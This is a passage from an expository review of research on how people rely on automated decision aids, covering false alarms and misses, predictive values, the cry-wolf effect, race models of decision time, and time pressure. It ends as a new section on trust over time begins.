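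People may work harder for a worse result because they don't realise that the aid is better than they are. The researchers told the students how accurate the aid was, but not how accurate the students were, and a student who feels sure of an answer may be right less often than they think. Feedback corrects this slowly, because the difference between 90% and 93% accuracy is three answers in 100 trials, which is hard to notice. People may also judge an aid more harshly for its visible mistakes than they judge themselves for their own, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

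People may also want to take part. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that operators see the job as teamwork, so they follow some of the advice and try to contribute something themselves. The instructions in the 2017 experiments encouraged this by reminding students that they were free to disagree with the aid and ending "Use your own best judgement". A student who copied every answer might reasonably have felt that they were not doing what the researchers wanted. I expect larger rewards and blunter instructions would reduce the waste, but the small effect of the points suggests they wouldn't remove it.

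In a similar task, McCarley (2020) found that people working with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together, which suggests that people are not bad at combining opinions in general. One possible explanation is that people give both opinions the same weight whether their partner is a person or an aid. Equal weighting is nearly ideal for two people, who are usually about equally good, but it fails when one partner is far more accurate than the other.

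Copying the aid is the best simple policy only because people in these experiments had no information that the aid lacked. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied professional radiologists, who often know things about a patient that the image doesn't show. AI predictions did not uniformly improve their diagnoses, even though such programs can match human experts and combining judgments helps most when both are about equally accurate. Giving the radiologists contextual information about the patient did improve their diagnoses. They would lose that benefit if they simply copied the program, but overriding it too readily would also waste its predictions.

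## How false alarms and missed events change what operators do

An alarm can be wrong by sounding when there is no problem (a *false alarm*) or by staying silent when there is one (a *miss*). Two aids that are both right 75% of the time can differ completely in which of these errors they make, so operators should treat them differently.

### One aid, two thresholds

Suppose a ship meets 200 other vessels, 100 of them on a dangerous course. Its collision alarm computes a risk score for each vessel and sounds when the score passes a threshold. This threshold works like the criterion in signal detection theory, except that a designer chooses it.

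| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for the 100 dangerous vessels | 90 | 60 |
| Alarms for the 100 safe vessels | 40 | 10 |
| Vessels judged correctly | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Alarms that are true | 90 of 130 (69%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Silences that are justified | 60 of 70 (86%) | 90 of 130 (69%) |

Both settings have the same reliability (75%) and sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.53). Raising the threshold only replaces 30 false alarms with 30 misses.

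The last two rows show the *predictive values*, which matter most to the crew:

positive predictive value = true alarms / all alarms

negative predictive value = justified silences / all silences

Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically set the alarm threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. The downside of a low threshold depends on how common the danger is.

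### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose an aid sounds an alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. If half of 10,000 cases are dangerous, it gives 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones, so an alarm is right 90% of the time. If only 1% are dangerous, it gives 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm is right about 8% of the time. The aid still judges 90% of all cases correctly, and a case with no alarm is now almost certain to be safe, as 8,910 of 8,920 are.

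The share of cases that are dangerous is the *base rate*, b. With HR for the hit rate and FAR for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

positive predictive value = HR × b / [HR × b + FAR × (1 − b)]

When b is small, false alarms from the many safe cases far outnumber the true alarms. A stricter threshold only partly solves this. If the designer raises it until only 1% of safe cases set off the alarm, the same aid catches just 59% of the dangers, and about 63% of its alarms are still false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive real-world detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because the dangers are so rare.

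That doesn't make it right to ignore them. An operator who can't investigate further should act on an alarm whenever its positive predictive value exceeds

cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + cost of ignoring a real danger)

If ignoring a real danger is 20 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, the operator should respond whenever the chance that an alarm is real is above 1/21, or just under 5%. When 8% of an aid's alarms are real, the operator should therefore respond to every one, even though eleven out of twelve will be false.

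### Compliance and reliance on silence

Operators depend on an alarm by responding when it sounds, which is called compliance, and by acting as if all is well when it is silent, which is called *reliance on silence*. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that these might be two separate dimensions of trust, after an experiment in which people only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

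Meyer later used this distinction to predict how a rational operator would behave. False alarms happen only when the alarm sounds and misses only when it is silent, so compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance on silence only on the negative predictive value. The crew with the low threshold should be a little sceptical of alarms but not check the radar when there is no alarm. The crew with the high threshold should respond to alarms at once and monitor the radar the rest of the time.

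If Meyer is right, lowering the alarm threshold reduces compliance somewhat but lets the crew safely attend to other work when no alarm sounds. But if false alarms also make people distrust the system when it is silent, lowering the threshold may reduce compliance without freeing the crew for other work.

### Whether false alarms make people distrust silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the prediction with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge designed to be hard to read. The gauge failed, meaning it left its safe range, on 40 of the 80 trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 60% of trials. One imperfect aid caught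 all 40 failures but gave false alarms on 32 of the other 40 trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

The compliance results matched Meyer's prediction. After a true alarm, students whose aid sometimes missed events pressed the key in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid sometimes gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

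False alarms seemed to make students less willing to rely on the aid's silence. The researchers measured how well students controlled the joystick in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they controlled the joystick much worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03.

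Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The frequent alarms may have been disruptive in themselves. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so they may have made students think the aid was bad in general. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. I find the last explanation hard to rule out, because this aid sounded on nine trials out of ten, always within a few seconds. Even a student who completely trusted its silence would have had a reason to look ahead. Dixon and colleagues object that these students responded more slowly, but people can prepare for a decision and still find it hard.

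*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) avoids this problem. In the experiment, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. In trials with lights, a red light two seconds before the grid indicated that the digit was there, and a green light indicated that it wasn't. Students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so misses were as easy to notice as false alarms. The researchers measured compliance as how far a red light lowered a student's criterion for reporting a 3, compared with trials without lights, and reliance on silence as how far a green light raised it.

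For two groups, green lights were right 90% of the time, while red lights were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. The students with the worse red lights did not rely on green lights at all, even though these were just as accurate as the other group's. For the other two groups, red lights were right 90% of the time, while green lights were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. This difference did not detectably change how students treated red lights. A general preference for better aids can't explain the contrast, since both changes raised the aid's overall reliability by the same amount, from about 81% to 92%. Each comparison involved only 30 people, though, so the study could have missed a small effect of misses on compliance.

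Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same one-sided pattern in criteria and response times. False alarms changed how people acted when the system gave no alarm, without a matching change in their reported confidence.

Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any sign that the aid is flawed makes them wary of assuming all is well when it gives no alarm. This explanation fits their results better than the idea that false alarms are easier to notice.

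Other experiments have not found that false alarms do more harm than misses. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) gave people a simulated baggage-screening task with an aid prone to either misses or false alarms. People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, which would fit with their trusting its alarms more. But the two kinds of error did not generally differ in their effects on accuracy or response time. Bartlett concludes that the extra harm from false alarms may be less robust than earlier work suggested. The aid was right 95% of the time, so people saw far fewer errors than the students whose aid was right 60% of the time.

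Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did better with a traffic alarm that gave more false alarms but fewer misses. Twelve pilots used an alarm that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters, and another twelve used one with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group detected conflicts much better (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and also did better at a simultaneous steering task. Wickens and Colcombe say they can't fully explain such a large gain. They also warn against extending the result to much lower thresholds, because about 70% of the second group's alarms were still true.

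Meyer's prediction about compliance has held up well, since misses don't seem to stop people from responding to alarms. The prediction about silence is less secure, because false alarms can make people distrust the system when it is silent. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses.

### What misses cost

When an aid misses failures, the main effect is that operators have to pay more attention themselves. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they had to watch the gauge themselves to do it. They also became too quick to report failures, doing so on 18% of the trials where the aid was correctly silent.

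Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, tracked the eye movements of 65 engineering students doing three simultaneous tasks in a simulated cockpit. Four groups had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of engine problems and gave no false alarms, and a fifth group had no alarm. Every group with an alarm caught more engine problems than the group without one, counting those caught by either the student or the alarm. However, students with the alarm that missed the most problems had to give more attention to the engines and did worse on one of their other tasks, a drawback that measuring engine problems alone would miss.

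Very rare misses create a different danger, because operators may stop looking altogether. That is part of the wider problem of reduced monitoring.

### The cry-wolf effect

When too many alarms are false, people respond slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

Getty and colleagues measured how the share of true warnings affected response speed by giving people a tracking task and paying them bonuses for accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings. People responded fast when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. In between, the response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow, so the average response time would have described almost nobody's behaviour. Given the bonuses and penalties, people's strategies were close to the best possible.

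In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students used probability matching, responding to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all alarms or none. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who matches by responding to a random 75% of them makes the right decision only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75% for someone who responds to all of them.

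A later study found much less matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students filled out orders while a red or green light showed the system's assessment of each container of product, which they couldn't inspect themselves. The system had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every group. Only the base rate differed, so red lights were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the group.

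By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true and to nearly all of them when 70% or more were true. The averages for the less accurate alarms looked like probability matching, but few individuals behaved that way. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three responded to nearly all, and 16 did something in between. Ignoring the alarms was sensible because the experiment penalised both errors equally and students who ignored alarms had more time for the orders. In a real chemical plant, ignoring alarms could be a terrible choice because a miss could be a disaster.

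The many false alarms did not make these students distrust green lights. When green lights were right at least 86% of the time, every group relied on them, even the group in which nine out of ten red lights were false. This supports Meyer, though not decisively. Only the base rate differed between groups, so the groups with the least accurate red lights had the most accurate green ones, which could have hidden any loss of trust.

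How people respond to a false alarm also depends on whether it makes sense to them, which predictive value doesn't measure. In a driving simulator, Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, gave two groups of drivers 17 collision warnings each. Only five (29%) came before a real threat. For one group, the other 12 sounded at random. For the other, they accompanied events such as a car parking, so drivers could see what had caused the warning even though they didn't need it. The random warnings reduced trust and compliance, while the understandable ones fostered both. Drivers could tell from the understandable warnings that the system was detecting real objects, but could learn from the random ones only that it was unreliable. The drivers heard warnings far more often than they would on a real road, where a field test of a similar system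 recorded about one per 100 miles.

### When operators can check

People have less reason to ignore alarms when they can check which ones are true. Manzey and colleagues repeated their experiment with 80 students who could open a heat image of any container, and the image always showed whether the product was good. Each check took about eight seconds, and the student couldn't work on the orders during that time.

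The cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms because many are false, almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored 90% of them. As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They handled 98% of alarms correctly when only 10% were true, but 82% when 70% were true, because they accepted more of the reliable alarms without checking.

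All this checking reduced the number of orders students completed. The three groups with the least accurate alarms averaged about 61, compared with 75 in the earlier experiment without checking. Students were also inconsistent about risk. When 90% of alarms were true, many accepted a 10% chance of responding to a false alarm. When 90% were false, they would not accept the same 10% chance of ignoring a real problem, although both errors lost them the same number of points.

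Students also responded to misses. They never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of them when accuracy fell to 93%.

Making each check take about 14 seconds instead of eight reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task reduced it much more. When 90% of alarms were false, students again ignored most alarms, and a quarter of that group ignored more than nine in ten. Access to the raw information therefore protects against the cry-wolf effect only if operators have time to use it. It would probably help less in many real settings, where a second look at an X-ray or a radar screen can fail to show whether the alarm was correct.

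### The pattern across studies

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies of people using an imperfect aid while doing another task. It separates *blind* responses, where people follow the aid without checking, from *cross-checking*, where they look at the raw information first.

Blind compliance rose by about 7.4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of alarms that were correct (a slope of .74). Blind reliance on silence rose by about 8.9 points for every 10-point increase in the share of silences that were correct (a slope of .89). The difference between the slopes was not statistically significant, so the analysis doesn't show that people are more sensitive to one kind of error than the other.

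Cross-checking fell as the aid improved, with a slope of −.52 for alarms and −.90 for silences. These figures are much less certain because they come from only three articles on alarms and two on silences. The same is true of Schuler's estimate that people switch from mostly checking to mostly following at a predictive value of about 70% for alarms and 60% for silences. Schuler remarks that this is close to the 70% reliability at which Wickens and Dixon found that aids start to help, but this may be a coincidence because predictive value and overall reliability are different quantities.

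The slopes also can't settle the dispute over Meyer's prediction, because Schuler compared compliance only with the accuracy of alarms and reliance on silence only with the accuracy of silences. The analysis needed to include both predictive values at once to detect a spillover. Schuler's own experiment, with 25 people in each of five conditions, offers some support for Meyer because participants adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences separately as they learned how accurate each was.

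## How advice changes the speed and accuracy of a decision

An operator who checks an alarm before acting responds later but makes fewer mistakes. Most decisions involve this *speed-accuracy trade-off*, because someone who answers sooner has gathered less evidence, and a misread number or a lapse of attention can then lead to a wrong answer. Psychologists have built mathematical models of the trade-off that predict both which answer a person will give and how long the person will take. These models are useful for studying automated advisors because people can use advice in different ways and still get the same number of answers right.

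### A race between two answers

Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, describe a decision as a race. Suppose an air traffic controller has to judge whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. In this model, the *linear ballistic accumulator*, each possible answer has its own tally of evidence. Both tallies rise in a straight line, each at its own rate, and the first to reach a threshold becomes the controller's answer. The time this takes is

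response time = (threshold − start) / rate + constant

The constant is the time needed to see the display and press a key.

Suppose the threshold is 100 and both tallies start at 20. Evidence for the right answer rises by 200 units per second and evidence for the wrong answer by 160. The tally for the right answer reaches the threshold in (100 − 20) / 200 = 0.40 seconds and the tally for the wrong answer in (100 − 20) / 160 = 0.50 seconds, so the controller answers correctly after 0.40 seconds plus the constant, which we omit from here on.

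With fixed numbers the controller would never make a mistake, so Brown and Heathcote let the starting points and rates vary at random from one decision to the next. If the wrong answer happens to start at 40, it reaches the threshold in 60 / 160 = 0.375 seconds and wins. If a more cautious controller set the threshold at 200, the right answer would take 180 / 200 = 0.90 seconds and the wrong one 160 / 160 = 1.00 second. The right answer would then win despite the wrong one's head start, but the decision would take about half a second longer.

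Caution can't fix every error, though. If the display is misleading and evidence for the wrong answer rises faster, the wrong answer reaches the threshold first when both answers start level, however high the threshold is.

### Two ways for advice to act

Advice can affect the race by speeding up the answer it recommends (*excitation*) or slowing down the other answer (*inhibition*). Suppose either effect changes an answer's speed by 50 units per second.

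| | Right answer finishes | Wrong answer finishes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.40 s | 0.50 s | Right after 0.40 s |
| Right advice slows the wrong answer | 0.40 s | 0.73 s | Right after 0.40 s |
| Right advice speeds the right answer | 0.32 s | 0.50 s | Right after 0.32 s |
| Wrong advice slows the right answer | 0.53 s | 0.50 s | Wrong after 0.50 s |
| Wrong advice speeds the wrong answer | 0.40 s | 0.38 s | Wrong after 0.38 s |

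Without advice, the right answer's rate is 200 and the wrong answer's is 160, so the right answer finishes first. Wrong advice can cause a mistake by cutting the right answer's rate to 150 or by raising the wrong answer's rate to 210. The controller responds more slowly than they would have without advice in the first case, and faster in the second.

We can't tell from accuracy whether the advice excites or inhibits, because only the response times differ between the two. With equal starting points, the winner depends only on the gap between the two rates, which the advice changes by 50 in both cases. If each rate varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 40, the controller is right 76% of the time alone, 94% with right advice and 43% with wrong advice.

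The difference matters for safety because, if excitation is strong enough, the recommended answer can reach the threshold before the controller has looked at the aircraft. Inhibition only slows the competing answer, so the controller still needs some evidence from the display to reach the threshold.

### Wrong advice costs time as well as accuracy

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used the model to find out which one people rely on. Twenty-four people each made 1,200 decisions with an automated aid and 1,200 without. On each trial, they had eight seconds to decide whether two aircraft, flying at the same altitude on crossing paths, would come within five nautical miles of each other. The aid's verdict appeared next to the aircraft. It was right 90% of the time, about as often as people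 were on their own.

| | Accuracy | Average time of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 89% | 2.0 s |
| Right advice | 94% | 2.1 s |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.5 s |

These times suggest that advice inhibits the answer it contradicts, making people slower to reach it. Right advice made people more accurate but no faster. When people gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took almost half a second longer than usual. If wrong advice had only sped up the wrong answer, people would have given the right answer mainly when they reached it quickly, so correct answers would have come no later than usual.

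In the fitted model, too, inhibition was strong and consistent across people, while excitation was weak. People barely changed their thresholds, so the aid had little effect on how careful they were. Strickland and colleagues also tested whether people read the advice first and gave the recommended answer a head start, but found no support for this.

Overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%, weighting the two kinds of trial by how often they occurred (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 73%). This is slightly better than the aid alone, whereas people in the dot-sorting and baggage experiments did worse than an aid that was better than they were. It is still below the maximum of roughly 95% that Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives for a person and an aid of these abilities. People who gained the most from right advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), which suggests they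 differed more in how much they used the aid than in how well they could tell when it was wrong.

The payment scheme makes the result harder to generalise. The penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for any other error. Someone who copied the aid on all 600 trials of a block would have gained 540 points, lost 540 and earned nothing. The researchers didn't reveal the exact penalties, but they warned participants that they would lose substantially more by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting right advice. This warning gave them a good reason to look at the aircraft first. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that people may use advice differently when the penalty for trusting a faulty aid is small.

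They also warn that an imperfect aid may be a bad choice for hurried work if it mainly inhibits, since it slows people down when it is wrong and doesn't speed them up when it is right. In the first session, people took 2.61 seconds on average with the aid and 2.22 without it. By the second session the gap had shrunk to 0.13 seconds and was no longer statistically significant by the researchers' strict standard, so practice may remove most of the delay. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) found that technologists who classify sleep recordings, like the students in the laboratory, took longer when a recommendation was wrong.

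### Better aids get a more direct say

If people inhibit because they don't want to depend on a fallible aid, they should be more willing to base their decisions on a very accurate one. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Automated decision aids*, using the same kind of air-traffic task and aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95% aid, they also accumulated evidence directly from its advice (excitation). The 95% aid influenced choices and response times more, and people trusted it more.

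People who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also reported more trust. This rare link between trust ratings and a specific step in making a decision suggests how trust could guide reliance, with people treating a trusted aid's advice as evidence in itself. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because people who based their decisions on the advice of a 95% accurate aid would usually be right, and that experience could have raised their trust. In the earlier experiment with 24 people, trust ratings were not significantly related to how much the aid changed anyone's accuracy or speed.

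*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence so far that people mostly inhibit when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to add excitation when it is better. Together with the evidence that people waste much of a good aid's help, this suggests that they change their strategy in the right direction but not far enough.

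The 2026 guide also reanalyses an experiment in which people judged aircraft conflicts while watching for certain call signs, which required a different key. Excitation would be risky here, because people could finish the conflict judgement before noticing the call sign. They seemed to hold it back, as the data were about 15 times more likely if excitation was lower during the double task than if it was the same in both conditions. But the analysis didn't clearly show any excitation in either condition, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

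The results for thresholds were clearer. People raised their thresholds for the conflict judgement when they also had to watch for call signs, which gave them more time to notice one. Their thresholds were also lower with the aid than without it, unlike in the first air-traffic experiment. An aid can therefore change how much evidence people need before they answer, as well as what they count as evidence.

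### What a deadline does to reliance

A deadline makes people decide on less evidence, which makes their own judgement less accurate but not the aid's. They should therefore rely on the aid more, so an increase in reliance under time pressure is not in itself a bias. For example, the baggage screener with a d′ of 1.68 and an aid that is right 93% of the time does best by overriding the aid on about 25 bags in 1,000. If a deadline cuts the screener's d′ to 1, their unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 69%, and they should override the aid on only about two in 1,000.

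Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of photographs to 129 people, each pair for two, five or ten seconds. After the photographs disappeared, each person decided whether the pair showed the same face, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and decided again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

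People changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look. Much of this difference arose because hurried first answers were worse, so people disagreed with the system more often, as Hua and colleagues point out. The averages in the paper imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. By a rough calculation, people gave way in a little under half of their disagreements with the system at either limit, so time pressure seems mainly to have given them more occasions to switch, rather than making them more willing to follow the system.

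The system raised accuracy most under the shortest time limit, but people's final accuracy was still far below the system's, at 78% with two seconds and 80% with ten. It is less clear whether time pressure made people worse at catching the system's errors. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by 44% of its initial level with the two-second limit and by 31% with the ten-second limit. The difference wasn't significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the same general pattern, but none of the effects were significant.

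People also relied somewhat more on advice under time pressure in other tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology with 28 participants, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on the automated aid when they had less time, and this improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable.

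Time pressure might help people make better use of a good aid's advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did as well as the aid or better.

That result hasn't held up well elsewhere. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for letters in a simulated medical image and used mouse movements to track how much of it they searched. Time pressure made unaided people less sensitive, but not people with a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Yet the person and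 the aid together were less sensitive than the aid alone, whatever the time limit. A good aid can therefore offset the effects of time pressure, but time pressure doesn't lead people to make full use of the aid.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each of a series of missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. A more transparent aid, which revealed more of the basis for its advice, helped people judge when to accept that advice, and they trusted the aid more. But the shorter limit reduced their accuracy and raised their workload even with the transparent aid. Extra information takes time to read, so it seems unlikely to fully make up for a lack of time.

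### Advice before or after one's own judgement

People can see an aid's advice before they form an opinion or after they have committed to one. Seeing it first saves effort, but the advice can then act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. People in a hurry may stop adjusting even sooner.

Two luggage-screening experiments tested how time pressure and the timing of an automated aid's advice affect accuracy. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In the first experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and the shorter limit made people less accurate with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came afterwards, and the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people without the aid. Shorter inspections never improved overall performance, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The results favour giving advice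 after the inspection, but the two orders were tested in separate experiments.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders directly. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used logical rules to choose the best medicine for each one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, though they could keep working on an alien after its time ran out.

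The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people chose. They scored accuracy by giving one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one.

| | Accuracy score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice first, no timers | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice second, no timers | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
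| No AI, timers | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, timers | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice second, timers | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the order of the advice made no significant difference. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien and overrelied on it more. Accuracy was about the same in both orders.

Whether that extra overreliance was a mistake depends on how much the saved time matters. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores roughly 22 points, while someone who sees it second treats about 22 and scores roughly 17. Showing the advice first is therefore better if untreated patients are the main problem. If a wrong prescription does lasting harm, treating more patients may not make up for it. The overreliance figures also include cases where people would have made the same poor choice without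 the AI.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without timers. Time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance on advice shown first. After working with timers, people kept working quickly when the timers disappeared, so habits formed under time pressure may persist once it ends. If so, researchers who test the same people in both conditions could easily underestimate the effect of time pressure.

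The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues on advice given after people form a first opinion. Less time for forming that opinion didn't consistently make people rely on the advice more, and less time for reconsidering usually made them rely on it less. People with no time to reconsider will probably keep their first answer. *Offloading Score* (2026) assumes that time pressure reliably increases reliance, and validates a new measure of reliance by checking whether it gives higher scores to programmers with one hour for a task than to those with four. That assumption is reasonable for programmers who can turn to AI tools at any point, but the same test would work poorly for advice that arrives after people have made up their minds.

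Advice that appears after people have begun to decide can also arrive too late. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people judged whether patients in urgent medical cases needed a blood transfusion. The aid had a correct recommendation in 306 cases, but in 103 of them people had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared. The recommendation led someone to replace a wrong answer with the right one in only 15 cases.

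A compromise is to let people judge first and interrupt them only if the aid's answer differs from theirs. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports a test of this. When the answers differed, people switched to the aid's answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling good advice from bad. Even so, overall accuracy did not differ significantly from when the advice appeared alongside the faces. One reason may be that people's first answers already matched the aid's in 89% of the cases where it was right, which left few errors for it to correct.

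Designers can also avoid giving a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares aids that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" aids, which help people evaluate possible answers. People took 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the hypothesis-driven aid, and neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly. However, people who received the recommendation needed less evidence to say "yes" than people with no aid, and they needed still less as the experiment went on. The hypothesis-driven aid had no such effect. This difference can matter when a false "yes" is harmful, even if the two aids are equally accurate.

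### Why a fast answer doesn't prove trust

A quick response is not a reliable sign that someone trusts the aid, because in the race model a person who ignores the advice can respond just as quickly. In the worked example, a person relied on correct advice, which sped up the right answer and reduced the response time from 0.40 to 0.32 seconds. A person who ignores the advice but hurries, lowering their threshold from 100 to 84, also answers in (84 − 20) / 200 = 0.32 seconds.

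Errors help to show whether someone is relying on the advice to decide or has lowered their threshold for deciding. Someone relying on the advice should make extra mistakes mainly when it is wrong, while someone with a lower threshold should make more mistakes on all trials, even those without an aid. Researchers who want to infer trust from speed therefore need many trials with right advice, many with wrong advice and many with no advice.

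Slow answers are just as ambiguous, since they can reflect either doubts about the advice's reliability or more caution in deciding. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people looked for fractures in X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human. They took longer when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. In the fitted model, this was because they set a higher threshold for deciding, while evidence accumulated at the same rate for both advisors. The same thing happened in a second experiment that presented the human advisors as expert radiologists. So people seem to have given the algorithm's advice as much weight as a human's but wanted more evidence before deciding. That extra caution could still reflect a broader lack of trust, which a trust questionnaire about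 accuracy might miss.

People in this study didn't lean towards either advisor before they weighed the evidence. *A race to belief* (2025) also found an almost exactly neutral starting point when people chose whether to consult an AI or a human in 30 situations. Evidence then built up towards the AI for factual questions and towards the human for social ones. A quick choice of the AI in that experiment could therefore simply mean that the question was clearly factual.

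The difficulty of the case can reverse the link between speed and agreement. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, people agreed with correct advice about a quarter of a second faster than they disagreed with it. On hard trials with wrong advice, they were about a tenth of a second faster when they disagreed. More plausibly, their speed reflected whether their own view of the image supported their answer, not how much they trusted the advice. If speed measured trust, they would have trusted the wrong advice on hard trials less when they followed it than when they rejected it.

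Swaroop and colleagues report that people who answered faster also overrelied more. The paper gives very low p-values for the correlations, −0.04 with timers and −0.02 without, but correlations this small are far too small to be significant in groups of fewer than 140 people. The figures may be regression slopes, in which case the strength of the relationship is unknown.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people stated a belief by moving a slider, saw an AI recommendation and could then move the slider again. Here, by contrast, those who took longer after the recommendation were more likely to change their belief and changed it by more. The paper warns against a causal reading, since deciding how far to move a slider also takes time. Even when people left the slider in place because the AI confirmed an extreme belief they already held, half spent at least two seconds on the decision.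 A researcher who treated speed as a sign of trust would rank these people as more trusting than those who changed their beliefs.

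## How experience builds trust, and how visible errors destroy it

Response times are a poor guide to trust, so researchers who want to see trust change have to ask people about it repeatedly. Most ask only once, at the end of an experiment. Two people can then give the same rating even though one has been losing trust for an hour and the other has been gaining it.

### Faults in a simulated plant

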